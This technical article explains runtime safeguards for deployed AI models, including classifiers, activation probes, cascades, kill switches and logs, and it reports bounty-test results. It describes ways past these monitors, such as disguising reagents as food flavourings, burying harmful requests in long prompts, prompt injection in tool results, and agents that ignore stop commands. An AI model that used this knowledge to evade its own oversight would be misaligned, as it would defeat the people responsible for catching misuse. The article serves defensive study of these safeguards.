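# Runtime filters, emergency stops and behaviour logs for deployed AI models

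## How a deployed model is served, and where it can be intercepted, stopped and recorded

A language model in commercial use runs on the servers of a provider such as Anthropic or Microsoft, and customers reach it over a network. Providers run other software around the model. Runtime filters read its inputs, outputs or actions and can block, hold or flag them. An emergency stop halts a request or a whole service that is already running. Logs record the inputs, the outputs and what the safeguards did, so that people can later work out what happened. These controls do not change the model itself, so the same model can run behind strict filters for one customer and looser ones for another, and operators can change the settings without retraining it.

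Suppose an online shop runs a customer-service agent. An agent is a model that pursues a task over many steps and can call on tools such as a browser or a payment system. This one has two tools, one that reads a customer's order record and one that pays a refund to the card used for the purchase. The shop's policy allows refunds of up to the purchase price within 30 days of delivery. A customer writes that her €40 kettle arrived with a cracked lid and asks for a refund.

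### The request path

Her message goes first to the shop's program, which adds the shop's standing instructions and a description of the two tools, then sends everything to the provider. The request then goes through a scheduling phase, which *On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Serving Systems* (2025) counts separately from the model's work. *Benchmarking KV-Cache Optimizations across Task Quality and System Performance for Long-Context Serving* (Agrawal and Mayer, 2026) describes the next steps. Software converts the text into tokens, numbered units that are often shorter than a word. In the prefill phase, the model processes the whole prompt in one pass and stores two sets of numbers for each token, called keys and values.

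During decoding, the next stage, the model produces its reply one token at a time. At each step it compares the newest token with all the stored keys, uses the result to weight the stored values, computes the next token from that, and adds a new key and value to the store. Because the store avoids repeated work, the work per step grows in proportion to N, the number of tokens so far, instead of N². Decoding ends when the model produces a special end token.

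Decoding produces one token at a time, so the provider can stop the output between any two tokens. The model computes its activations (intermediate numbers) at every step anyway, so a detector can use them without running a second large model.

Most chat services stream their replies, which means they turn each token back into text and send it as soon as it is generated. Anthropic's *Streaming messages* describes a format in which one event opens the message, many small events carry fragments of text (a fragment can begin in the middle of a word), and an event near the end gives the reason the model stopped. The customer therefore starts reading before the reply is finished. A filter that needs the complete reply has to hold it back, while a filter that runs during streaming has to work from unfinished text, some of which the customer may already have seen.

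### What an agent adds

The model cannot look up an order or move money. As Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains, the model outputs a structured request that names a tool and its arguments, other software carries out the operation, and the result goes back into the conversation. The cracked kettle takes three rounds:

1. The shop's program sends the customer's message and the tool descriptions. The model's response asks for the order record, with the order number as argument, and gives tool use as the reason for stopping.
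2. The program fetches the record and sends a second request that contains everything so far plus the record. This time the response asks for a refund of €40.
3. The program pays the refund and sends a third request with the confirmation. The model writes a closing reply to the customer and asks for no more tools, and the loop ends.

An agent's trajectory is the whole sequence of reasoning, tool calls and results in one task. The shop's own code always runs between the request for a refund and the payment, and it can check the amount, ask an employee or decline. The shop cannot add such a check to every tool. Anthropic runs web search and code execution on its own servers, and the operation has usually finished by the time the shop's program receives the response, so only Anthropic could check it beforehand.

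### Where a filter can sit

Microsoft supports four intervention points in Foundry, its platform for building on AI models: the user's input, the tool call, the tool's response and the final output. The two tool points were still in preview and available only for agents. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes filters at two more points between input and output. An exchange classifier evaluates the response together with its prompt, in batches of tokens, while the response is still being generated. An activation probe is a small classifier that reads the protected model's internal numbers instead of its text.

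| Point on the path | What a check can read there | What it might catch at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The customer's message, before any reply exists | A request for something forbidden |
| Inside the model | Activations, token by token | The same request, from the model's internal state instead of the wording |
| Growing reply | The prompt and the reply so far | Dangerous instructions, after the first lines |
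| Tool call | The tool's name and arguments | A refund of €400 on a €40 order |
| Tool response | Whatever text the tool returns | Instructions to the model that an outsider has planted in an order note |
| Finished reply | The complete text | Another customer's address |

A classifier for dangerous text would give a €400 refund request a low score because the request contains no forbidden content. The mistake can be detected only by comparing the request with the order record and the refund policy, which belong to the shop. But the shop has no access to the activations of a hosted model. The provider and the shop therefore control different points on the path, and neither can cover all of them alone.

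### The control path

Operators also need a way to change settings, revoke access and stop work. This control path is separate from the path that user traffic takes. AWS, in *Control planes and data planes*, traces the idea to network routers, where the data plane moves packets according to rules and the control plane creates and distributes those rules. At the shop, the kettle conversation travels on the request path, while lowering the refund ceiling, withdrawing the agent's payment credential and switching the agent off happen on the control path.

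The trade publication TechTarget recommends placing an agent's kill switch outside the model's reasoning loop. This is sound advice because a stop command sent on the request path reaches the model as text, alongside text from customers, and its effect depends on how the model was trained. Withdrawing a payment credential, by contrast, blocks payments made with it whatever the model outputs. TechTarget's own reason is that an agent able to ignore a stop command will ignore it, but it offers no evidence for such a general claim.

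Separating the control plane from the data plane creates a problem for emergency stops. Control planes are complicated and statistically more likely to fail than data planes. AWS's *Static stability* describes how Amazon's engineers design for this by having the data plane keep its existing state and continue working when the control plane is down. This is useful for an ordinary web service, but an agent that is paying out wrong refunds when the control path fails would go on paying them with its last valid permissions. TechTarget proposes that an agent switch to a locked or limited mode when it loses contact with its control plane, though a network fault would then halt healthy agents too.

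### How intercepting, stopping and recording depend on one another

Intercepting means acting on one item of traffic before it takes effect, for instance by holding a refund until an employee approves it. Stopping means ending something that is already running and keeping it from resuming. Recording means saving enough of the traffic and the safeguards' decisions to reconstruct a trajectory later.

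Suppose an error in the shop's instructions leads the agent to refund sixty orders in an hour, all long past the 30-day limit. A filter that compares each refund with the purchase price passes them all. The pattern is visible only in the log, where an employee notices sixty refunds instead of the usual five and orders a stop. The quickest way to do this is to block every call to the refund tool at the gate where the filter sits. The log is also the only way to find the sixty payments afterwards and check that there were no others.

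*AI Kill Switches*, a policy brief by Ji, Feldgoise, Miller and colleagues from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, defines a kill switch as a means of rapidly shutting down processes believed to be contributing to an ongoing harmful event. According to the brief, someone may first have to establish where the incident originates, what the least disruptive intervention that would end it is, who owns that mechanism, and how to verify the result. Without records, an operator cannot locate the source or confirm that the stop worked.

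Developers can easily miss a filter's interventions. When one of Anthropic's classifiers cuts off a response, the developer's software receives a reply that is marked as successful but has the stop reason "refusal". Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* warns that monitoring based only on error rates will not show these events, and advises developers to track refusals separately.

The phrase "circuit breaker" has two unrelated meanings here. One is an automatic breaker, a switch that cuts off a service when a measured signal passes a limit. Household breakers cut the power when the current is too high, stock exchanges halt trading after a steep fall in prices, and some programs stop calling another program that keeps failing. For an agent, the signal might be spending or the rate of tool calls, so the shop could have a breaker that trips at twenty refunds an hour. The other is a training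 method, also called representation rerouting, which Zou, Phan and colleagues introduced in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024). This method alters the model so that its internal state breaks down when it starts to produce harmful content, and it doesn't give the operator a switch.

### How filters err, and how they break down

Many filters use a classifier, a model that scores how likely a text is to belong to a forbidden category. The filter acts when the score is above a set threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, it blocks a message that scores 0.85 and lets through one that scores 0.75. A lower threshold catches more harmful messages but also more harmless ones.

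A false positive is harmless traffic that a filter flags. For example, a filter for violent content might block a customer's question about why her bath bombs have not arrived.

The flag rate is the share of all traffic that a filter flags, whether rightly or wrongly. If the shop receives 10,000 messages a day and the filter flags 20, the flag rate is 0.2%. If 15 of those 20 turn out to be harmless, there were 15 false positives. Counting the flagged messages is enough to measure the flag rate, but someone has to judge each one to find the false positives. Cunningham and colleagues ran their newest system for a month on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a shadow deployment, where the filter's verdicts do not affect users. They report a flag rate of 0.05%, or five queries in 10,000, which does not show how many of the five were false positives. They compare this with the 0.38% reported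 for an earlier system in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). The two figures do not measure quite the same thing, because the earlier one is the increase in refusals on a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 more refusals.

Safeguards can also fail completely, so someone has to decide in advance whether traffic then continues or stops. A safeguard that fails open lets traffic through. According to an older edition of Microsoft's documentation for Azure, its cloud service, a request completed without filtering if the content filter was down or could not finish in time, and the only sign was an error message inside the response. A safeguard that fails closed stops the traffic. If the shop's refund check fails closed when it is unreachable, no refund goes out until it returns, and honest customers wait for their money. The shop can choose separately for each safeguard, since an unfiltered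 answer about delivery times does it little harm, while an unchecked payment may lose it a lot of money.

### Why refusal training does not make filters redundant

Developers also train models to decline harmful requests. Anthropic uses both this training and filters, and its documentation distinguishes a refusal that the model writes itself from an intervention by a streaming classifier.

One reason is that refusal training can fail. Zou and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that its developer had trained to refuse, on a standard collection of harmful requests. The model complied with 12.4% of them without any attack, and with 38.1% on average across that condition and nine kinds of attack. These results are for a small 2024 model, so they do not give the failure rate of a current one, and the most effective attacks needed access to the model's internals, which customers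 of a hosted service do not have. But the weakness is structural, because the same computation that processes the attacker's text also produces the refusal. A separate classifier adds a second obstacle, and the attacker has to get past both with the same words.

Cunningham and colleagues go further and assume that the whole system's robustness depends mainly on the classifier. They rely on this assumption to compare filters that protected two different Claude models, and they base it on the 2025 work on the earlier system rather than on a new test.

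Zou and colleagues also criticised filters as cumbersome, resource-intensive and often still vulnerable. The objection about resources is now much weaker. The 2025 system added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model, and Cunningham and colleagues report that their production system needs 3.5% of the computing of the previous generation of filters. The objection about vulnerability still has some force, because human testers found one serious way past the production system in about 198,000 attempts. If a filter fails open, the model's own refusals are the only protection left on that part of the path, which is a good reason to keep both filters and refusals.

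Refusal training also covers less than a filter can. It teaches a model to decline certain kinds of request, and these do not include refunding a customer for a broken kettle, even when the amount is wrong. A rule in the shop's code can check the amount of every refund against the order record. The model's refusals are also harder to count because they are ordinary text, which a program cannot easily tell from other replies, while classifier interventions at Anthropic come with a stop reason and a policy category that can be logged.

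## Classifiers that read prompts and responses

### Four kinds of text filter

The simplest text filter is a fixed rule, which checks a text for listed words or a pattern, such as sixteen digits in a row, and reports only whether it found a match. The kettle shop could use one to block any reply containing something shaped like a card number. Fixed rules take almost no computing power, and an employee can find out exactly why one was triggered. But they don't account for meaning. A rule against the word "exploded" blocks a message from a customer whose glass kettle exploded, and lets through a dangerous request that uses other words.

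An input classifier is a trained model that reads the prompt and returns a score before the deployed model replies. Because it has learned from examples, it can recognise a forbidden request in wording that isn't on any list. Stopping a request at this point also saves the computation needed to generate an answer. But the same prompt can lead to very different replies, and the classifier has to score it without seeing the reply. A question about how a poison works, for example, may produce textbook pharmacology or details much more useful to a poisoner. Some attackers also split a request into harmless-looking fragments that the deployed model combines only when it answers.

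An output classifier reads the reply without the prompt. This makes it a more direct check for harm than reading the prompt, since the reply is harmless when the model declines a dangerous question. It fails when the meaning of the reply depends on the prompt. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary of the work by Cunningham and colleagues, mentions attackers who had the model refer to chemical reagents as food flavourings, so the reply alone would have seemed to be about cooking.

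Anthropic's 2025 system combined an input classifier with an output classifier. According to Anthropic, the system cut the success rate of jailbreaks, which are prompting strategies meant to get past a model's safeguards, from 86% to 4.4%. But both weaknesses remained because neither classifier read the whole exchange.

Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced the pair with a single exchange classifier, which scores the prompt alone first and then continues scoring as the reply is generated. The new classifier needed no special training. They had already adapted Claude Haiku 3.5, one of Anthropic's small models, as an input classifier, and they gave it the reply as well as the prompt. The change increased computation by about 50%, because a smaller model had previously scored the replies.

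Even an exchange classifier reads only one conversation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for the model released in September, warns that a user can combine individually permissible steps, across sessions and accounts, into a harmful workflow. No single exchange then contains anything to flag.

### From a written policy to training data

A classifier learns from labelled examples. Conversations about making chemical weapons are rare in ordinary traffic, so Anthropic generates its examples artificially. It starts from a document it calls a constitution, which states in ordinary language which content is allowed. In Anthropic's example, Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not help synthesise Schedule 1 chemicals, the group that the Chemical Weapons Convention controls most strictly.

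To turn such a rule into training data, a developer can give a language model the permitted half and have it write exchanges that fit, perhaps with a student who wants to balance an equation. The model then receives the forbidden half and writes exchanges that break the rule. The developer knows which half produced each exchange and can label it accordingly, so nobody has to sort thousands of dangerous texts by hand. The most instructive examples lie close to the line, such as a question about why nerve agents are toxic and a request for a way to make one. The developer can also have the model rewrite examples in other languages or in the style of known attacks. Training then adjusts the classifier until its scores separate permitted exchanges from forbidden ones.

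The last step is to choose the threshold. For their exchange classifier and the system before it, Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold so that the filters refused 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of a million real conversations with ChatGPT.

This method keeps the policy readable. To permit a topic, Anthropic can edit the rule, generate new examples and retrain the classifier. But the classifier learns from dangerous conversations written by a language model, and real people may write differently. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that training data closer to production traffic could give better classifiers. They also warn that a team that relies only on synthetic tests can overfit its system to a limited set of cases, so they keep paying people to attack theirs.

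### Open safeguard models

A company that runs its own model, or wants a second check on someone else's, can download a ready-made classifier. Three families are widely used, and they differ mainly in who decides what is forbidden.

Qwen3Guard comes from Alibaba's Qwen team. *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety test for Arabic language models, describes versions with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The generative version labels a prompt or response as safe, unsafe or controversial and gives a category of harm, such as violent acts. For a response, it also reports whether the model refused. A second version gives a verdict after every token. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) explains that operators can choose strict mode, which counts controversial text as unsafe, or loose mode, which counts it as safe. A toy shop might choose strict mode, while a newspaper using the same model might choose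 loose mode.

The operator writes the whole policy for OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which comes in versions with 20 and 120 billion parameters. The model reads the policy along with the conversation and reasons about it before giving a verdict. *CourtGuard* (2026) asked for a 1 or a 0 under a policy that prohibits medical advice without any disclaimer but allows general information that recommends seeing a professional. *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025) supplied Llama Guard's 14 hazard categories and asked for a structured record that included a rationale. If the kettle shop forbade its agent to give legal advice about warranties and later found the rule too broad, it could reword the rule the same afternoon. Anthropic would have to retrain a constitutional classifier to make such a change. But gpt-oss-safeguard has to process the policy and generate its reasoning at every check, which takes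 more computing than returning a label.

Meta's Llama Guard uses a standard list of hazards. *PGuard* (November 2026) still used the 12-billion-parameter Llama Guard 4 as a baseline for newer filters.

| Model | Input | Output | Categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | A prompt or a response | Safe, controversial or unsafe; a category of harm; for a response, whether the model refused | Fixed by the developer |
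| gpt-oss-safeguard | A conversation and a written policy | A verdict in the format that the operator asks for, after reasoning | Written by the operator |
| Llama Guard 4 | A prompt or a response, with or without images | Safe or unsafe, with the hazards that apply | A standard list of 14 hazards |

Good comparisons between these models are hard to find. *Reasoned Safety Alignment* reports that the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard resisted a set of jailbreaks better than Llama Guard did, though not as well as the paper's own training method. But the paper used Llama Guard to judge the answers, so Llama Guard's mistakes affect the scores.

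All filters of this kind have difficulty with harm that a text only implies. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026) tested gpt-oss-safeguard-120B on instructions for a robot. One of them explains that a cat sits on the stove every evening and that the hot surface will burn her paws, then tells the robot to turn on the stove. The model flagged none of the 51 instructions at this level of explicitness in any of three runs, under either of two policies. The threshold may partly explain this, because the model flagged an instruction only if its score was within a hundred-millionth of the highest possible score. Scores were so tightly bunched near the top that the verdicts on some other instructions changed between runs. An operator who wants a dependable cut-off from a reasoning classifier should test for this, for instance by running the same texts several times.

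### What a cascade costs

Nearly all traffic is harmless, and running a large classifier on all of it is expensive. A cascade runs a cheap check on everything and passes only suspicious exchanges to an expensive one. The average cost per exchange is

C = C₁ + f × C₂

where C₁ is the cost of the first check, C₂ is the cost of the second, and f is the share of traffic that the first check passes on.

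In the two-stage cascade that Cunningham and colleagues built, the first classifier uses about a third as much compute per exchange as the second and escalates about 10% of traffic. The cascade therefore uses about 43% of the compute needed to run the second classifier on everything (0.333 + 0.10 = 0.433). The first stage accounts for about 77% of the cascade's compute because it runs on every exchange.

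Further savings therefore have to come mostly from the first stage. Halving the share of escalated traffic to 5% lowers the total cost by about 12%, while halving the cost of the first check lowers it by 38%. At these prices, running the second classifier on all traffic is cheaper than the cascade if more than two thirds of traffic gets escalated. The later production system uses an activation probe as its first stage, which costs almost nothing, and escalates about 5.5% of traffic, so C is roughly 0.055 × C₂.

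The two-stage system's measured compute was 5.4 times lower than the single exchange classifier's, but only part of that saving came from the cascade. The newer second-stage classifier would have cut compute by a factor of three on its own, which leaves a factor of 1.8 for the cascade. The formula gives 2.3, but it is only a rough guide here because the published inputs are rounded.

A cascade also changes the consequences of an error. When the first stage flags a harmless exchange, the operator runs a second check and the user notices nothing. Developers can therefore give the first stage a low threshold, and Cunningham and colleagues set theirs so that it flagged the vast majority of attacks from their internal tests. The second stage can't catch an attack that the first has missed, because it only reads exchanges that the first has flagged. Suppose the first stage catches 95% of attacks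 and the second catches 90% of those it receives. The cascade then catches 85.5%, and improving the second stage could never raise this above 95%.

### Testing Constitutional Classifiers++

Cunningham and colleagues released their results in January 2026, and the work later appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations. They compared four systems: their own implementation of the 2025 pair of classifiers, the single exchange classifier, the two-stage cascade, and the production system with the probe.

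The tests were a bounty programme. Participants received access to a protected Claude model and eight target questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They had to find a universal jailbreak, a single prompting strategy that gets past the safeguards on most forbidden questions in a field. The maximum reward ranged from $25,000 to $35,000, depending on the campaign.

Grading relied on language models. For each question, a model without safeguards wrote an answer, and graders turned the important points of such answers into a checklist. A participant's answer counted as harmful if it met at least half as many checklist items as the unprotected model's answer did. A strategy that produced harmful answers to more than five of the eight questions counted as a high-risk vulnerability. Cunningham and colleagues then divided the number of these vulnerabilities by the number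 of queries. They left out participants if the classifiers refused 5% or less of their queries, since some of these people may have been using the free access for other purposes.

| System | Computing cost, relative to the last generation | Attempts | Serious weaknesses found | Weaknesses per thousand attempts | Refusals in production |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation (input and output classifiers) | 100% | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
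| Exchange classifier | 150% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Production system | 3.5% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The drop in extra computing is large and plausible. Anthropic says the production system adds roughly 1% to computing when it guards traffic to Claude Opus 4.

The evidence on robustness is thinner because the rates depend on very few events. At the last generation's rate, testers would have found 3.7 serious weaknesses on average in 198,000 attempts, and by chance they would have found one or none about 12% of the time. The difference between the production system and the two systems just above it in the table could easily be luck. Pooling the three newer systems, all of which read prompt and reply together, gives a firmer comparison. Testers found eight weaknesses in 993,000 attempts on these systems, less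 than half the last generation's rate.

The test conditions also changed over time. Before testing the cascade, Cunningham and colleagues replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants the old questions with their checklists to practise on, and shifted the rewards towards attacks that answered more questions. The protected model also changed, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 for the oldest system to Opus 4 for the next two and Sonnet 4.5 for the last. Better instructions should make testers more productive, which would count in favour of the newer systems, but nobody knows how much any of these changes affected the results.

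Time is another way to measure how hard a system is to break. On the last generation, participants found four strategies that worked on all eight questions, after 27 hours on average by their own account. They found one such strategy for the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. The bounty programme produced none for the cascade. Participants also found none for the production system in an estimated 1,736 hours, and its single serious weakness took 30 hours to find. However, a clean record does not rule out such a strategy. According to a footnote, expert testers outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools.

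Cunningham and colleagues measured the table's 0.073% in production, using their own implementation of the 2025 system's design. It is a different baseline from the 0.38% reported for the 2025 system. The production system's 0.05% is 87% lower than the 0.38%, which is the drop Anthropic advertises, but only about 32% lower than the 0.073%. The second comparison is fairer because Cunningham and colleagues measured both figures themselves. It also shows, as the 87% figure does not, that the production system refuses slightly more than the exchange classifier or the cascade did. Anthropic's summary mistakenly describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries.

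The participants came from outside Anthropic, which makes the test much better than one in which a company attacks its own product, but Anthropic still built these systems, chose the questions, designed the grading and published the results. Cunningham and colleagues thank the UK and US government institutes for AI testing and the research organisation FAR.AI for attacking various versions, but give no separate results for any of them. Because all eight questions concerned weapons of mass destruction, the kettle shop cannot use the figures to judge how well a similar classifier would catch fraud or harassment. Those fields have different boundaries between permitted and forbidden content, and probably much more harmless traffic close to those boundaries.

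### OpenAI's two-tier monitor

OpenAI also uses a cascade, but its first stage checks a message's subject, while Anthropic's checks for signs of an attack. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) describes a fast classifier that determines whether a message concerns biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. It doesn't try to distinguish legitimate users from malicious ones. Messages on these subjects go to a reasoning model similar to gpt-oss-safeguard, which classifies the response using OpenAI's threat categories and blocks it if the risk is high. In biology, the restrictions cover, for example, help with troubleshooting an experiment on a respiratory virus or improving a method for growing a toxin. Organisations that OpenAI has vetted can get some of this help.

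Recognising a subject is easier than recognising an intention, so OpenAI's first tier has a simpler task than Anthropic's. The drawback is that f in the cost formula depends on who is using the model. Almost none of the kettle shop's traffic would reach the second tier, but most of a university biology department's might, in which case the first tier would save OpenAI very little computing.

OpenAI reports the monitor's recall, the share of dangerous examples it flags. For biology, recall was 94.8% overall, 87.7% on prompts and 89.7% on generated text. For cybersecurity, it was 80.6% overall. OpenAI chose difficult examples, including borderline cases from real traffic, conversations from its own investigations and synthetic cases, so recall on more obvious misuse may well be higher.

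The monitor missed 12.3% of the biology prompts and 10.3% of the replies. If these misses were independent, it would miss both in about 1.3% of conversations, but the overall miss rate was 5.2%. If the overall figure counts a conversation as caught when the monitor flags either the prompt or the reply, conversations with innocent-looking prompts seem more likely than others to have innocent-looking replies. A second reading by the same monitor would then add less protection than it would if the misses were independent.

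Recall alone cannot show whether a filter is good, since a monitor that flagged every message would score 100%. OpenAI's results for the monitor don't include a false positive rate, but an outside test of GPT-6 Astra, which has the same two tiers, measured responses to both harmful and harmless requests. OpenAI reports that the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model of the July family. Astra answered 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99% for Sol, so the share it turned away was nearly five times as large (4.7% against 1%). These results include refusals written by the model itself, so they cannot show whether the model or the monitor improved.

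The cybersecurity safeguards did worse in independent testing. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found universal jailbreaks in every round of its tests on GPT-5.6, often within hours. However, the institute had access that ordinary attackers lack, including the second-tier monitor's reasoning and immediate feedback on the monitor's labels.

### What can follow a flag

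When a filter blocks a prompt or response, the user usually gets no answer, or only the part that arrived before the filter acted. This is enough for a genuine attack, but a false positive can be a nuisance with no obvious remedy, because the user may not know which words triggered the filter and cannot explain an honest purpose to it.

Switching to a less capable model is a milder response. GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models, and OpenAI acknowledges that this creates friction for harmless users. ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex therefore let users easily retry a blocked prompt on a weaker model. A security student whose homework triggers the filter can then get a somewhat worse answer instead of none. This makes sense as long as the weaker model cannot do much damage with the same request, which developers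 will have to recheck as their smaller models improve.

Other responses apply to the whole account rather than a single message, so they can reflect patterns that exchange classifiers cannot detect. When an account passes certain risk thresholds, OpenAI may send it for a deeper automated review and in some cases to a human reviewer. A reviewer could learn little from one blocked question about a toxin, but more from twenty in a week, each slightly more specific than the last. Depending on the findings, OpenAI can monitor the account more closely, apply stricter blocking, restrict its access to advanced biology or cybersecurity capabilities, suggest that the user apply for vetted access, or suspend or ban it.

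The model itself can also be stricter with some accounts. OpenAI trained Astra with a second, more cautious boundary for refusals and switches it on for accounts that it considers high risk. Under this setting, the model declines most cybersecurity requests that could serve both attack and defence, including many that it would answer for other users. Its answer to a question can therefore depend on the user's history.

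Account sanctions are harder to target when the provider's customer is a business that serves the public. The kettle shop is a single customer to OpenAI, so banning it over one abusive visitor would cut off everyone who wants a refund. OpenAI lets such businesses attach a safety identifier to their traffic so that it can trace behaviour to a particular end user and act against that person alone. The identifier is optional. Leaving it out saves the shop a little programming work, but gives OpenAI fewer ways to respond to abuse without affecting the shop's honest customers.

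## Detection and interruption inside the model

Text classifiers check a model's input and output, while activation probes and representation rerouting work on the numbers the model computes in between.

### What activations are

A language model processes text through a series of layers. Each token enters the first layer as a list of numbers, called activations. Every layer adjusts the list, partly by drawing on the lists of earlier tokens, and passes it to the next layer. The model uses the last layer's list to choose the next token. Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, has 62 layers with 5,376 activations per token in each, or about 333,000 per token in total (Ji, 2025, *Gemma explained*).

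Because each layer draws on earlier tokens, the activations depend on context. The word "heat" produces different activations in a soup recipe and in instructions for making a nerve agent. A single activation seldom has a clear meaning, but some combination of activations may be high in dangerous conversations and low in others. An activation probe measures such a combination.

### From activations to a probability

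The simplest probe is linear. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and turns the sum into a probability:

z_t = w · ψ_t + b

p_t = 1 / (1 + e^(−z_t))

Here ψ_t is the list of activations at token t, w is the list of weights, b is the constant, z_t is the raw score, and p_t is the estimated probability that the exchange is harmful. Suppose there were only three activations, 2, −1 and 0.5, with weights 1.5, −1 and 2 and a constant of −3. The raw score would be 3 + 1 + 1 − 3 = 2, which gives a probability of 88%. A raw score of 0 gives 50%, and a score of −3 gives 5%.

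A developer trains the probe by running the protected model on labelled exchanges and adjusting the probe's weights until its probabilities fit the labels. The protected model does not change. Cunningham and colleagues joined the activations from all layers into one list and had the probe produce a score at every token, so that it could act before the reply was finished.

A single token can get a high score by accident. During training, Cunningham and colleagues therefore averaged the raw scores over a window of 16 tokens:

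z̄_t = (z_t + z_(t−1) + … + z_(t−15)) / 16

If one token scores 12 and the other fifteen score −2 each, the average is about −1.1, which corresponds to a probability of 25%. Without averaging, the one token would push the probability to almost 100%. A passage in which all sixteen tokens score 2 still averages 2. Windows much shorter or longer than 16 tokens gave worse results.

In deployment they replaced the window with a running average:

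m_t = α × z_t + (1 − α) × m_(t−1)

The constant α, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly old scores lose influence. For each conversation in progress, the server only has to keep one number from token to token, whereas the window would require it to keep the most recent scores.

### Training on exchanges that turn harmful late

The training labels apply to whole exchanges, but the probe has to classify unfinished ones. Suppose two exchanges both begin with a student asking how nerve agents affect the body and the model explaining which enzyme they block. In exchange A, the student then gets the model to give production instructions, so the exchange is labelled "harmful". In exchange B, the student asks about antidotes, and the exchange is labelled "harmless".

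The activations are identical throughout the shared opening, so the probe has to give both exchanges the same probability p there. Ordinary training uses a penalty called cross-entropy, which is −ln p for a harmful exchange and −ln(1 − p) for a harmless one. The sum of the two is lowest at p = 0.5, so the trained probe would give a textbook explanation a 50% probability of being harmful. The developer could set a high threshold to let such explanations through, but would then miss some real attacks.

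Cunningham and colleagues instead gave each token's penalty a weight that grows with its score:

L = Σ g_t × CE_t, where g_t = e^(z̄_t/τ) / Σ_s e^(z̄_s/τ)

CE_t is the cross-entropy at token t, and the weights g_t add up to 1 over the exchange. The constant τ, which is set to 1, controls how strongly the highest scores dominate. If τ were very large, all tokens would count equally.

Suppose the probe scores each token −4 in the 100-token opening of exchange A and +4 in the 20 tokens of instructions that follow. The opening then receives about 0.2% of the weight, so the probe can rate it harmless with almost no penalty. With equal weights, the opening would account for nearly the whole penalty.

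This weighting increases the penalty for false alarms. If the probe scores ten of the 120 tokens in exchange B at +4 and the rest at −4, the ten tokens receive more than 99% of the weight, and the penalty is about 4.0, compared with 0.35 under equal weights. The larger penalty is appropriate because a single flag can cut off a harmless reply. Weighting tokens by the absolute value of their scores would not work, because it would again penalize the probe for confidently scoring A's opening as harmless.

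### The probe experiments

Cunningham and colleagues trained a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 and tested it on about 7,000 exchanges in which people tried to get information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The training data contained nothing from these attackers. Each detector again used a threshold at which it refused 0.1% of WildChat. An attack counted as successful if the complete reply was harmful and the detector had not flagged it at any token.

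When the probe used activations from all layers, the attack success rate was about 1.4%. It did better than the smaller of the two text classifiers in the cascade from the same work and almost as well as the larger one. Probes that used fewer layers did worse. Adding either the averaging or the weighted loss lowered the attack success rate, and using both lowered it most. Training on more than a quarter of the data brought no improvement.

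The 1.4% figure probably underestimates how often real attacks would succeed. A flag on the last line counts as a successful defence, although the attacker may already have read everything above it. The attacks were also recorded in advance, so no attacker could adapt to the probe. Both problems affect the text classifiers too, so the comparison between detectors is more reliable than the 1.4% figure.

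The probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the text classifiers did. WildChat consists of general conversations, so a threshold that refuses one in a thousand of them may refuse a biology student's questions much more often. This is a good reason to have the probe escalate an exchange rather than refuse it.

In the production system, the second stage combines the probe's raw score with that of a text classifier:

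z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

Suppose the biology student's question gets 3 from the probe and −5 from the classifier. The combined score is 1.65 − 2.25 = −0.6, so with a threshold of zero the filter lets the question through. If the classifier score were −2, the combined score would be 0.75 and the filter would block the question.

In the tests on recorded attacks, combining the probe with a text classifier let through substantially fewer attacks than using either alone. It also beat a combination of two text classifiers, which takes more computation to run. The probe and the text classifier ranked the attacks less similarly than the two text classifiers did, so each could make up for more of the other's mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights for the combinations on the same attacks that they used to measure success. This makes the results too favourable,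 but probably only slightly, because equal weights did nearly as well.

### Why a probe costs almost nothing

A linear probe needs one multiplication and one addition for each activation. Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers of 5,376 activations, so probing all of them takes 2 × 62 × 5,376, or about 667,000, operations per token. Cunningham and colleagues give 377,000 for the same model, but they assume 46 layers of 4,096 activations, which doesn't match the structure Ji reports.

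The correction makes no practical difference. A separate text classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 12,000 times as many as the probe. The activations require no extra computation, because the protected model produces them anyway.

### Google's probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's work on probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers worked with Gemini 2.5 Flash and examined only prompts. Their main difficulty was long prompts. Gemini accepts about a million tokens, so an attacker can put a short harmful request into a huge collection of ordinary code. A probe that averages its scores over the whole prompt then misses the request, because the many low scores outweigh the few high ones.

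| Detector | Attacks missed in long prompts | Harmless long prompts flagged | Disguised attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over the prompt | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 14.2% | 8.63% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 43.4% | 3.53% |
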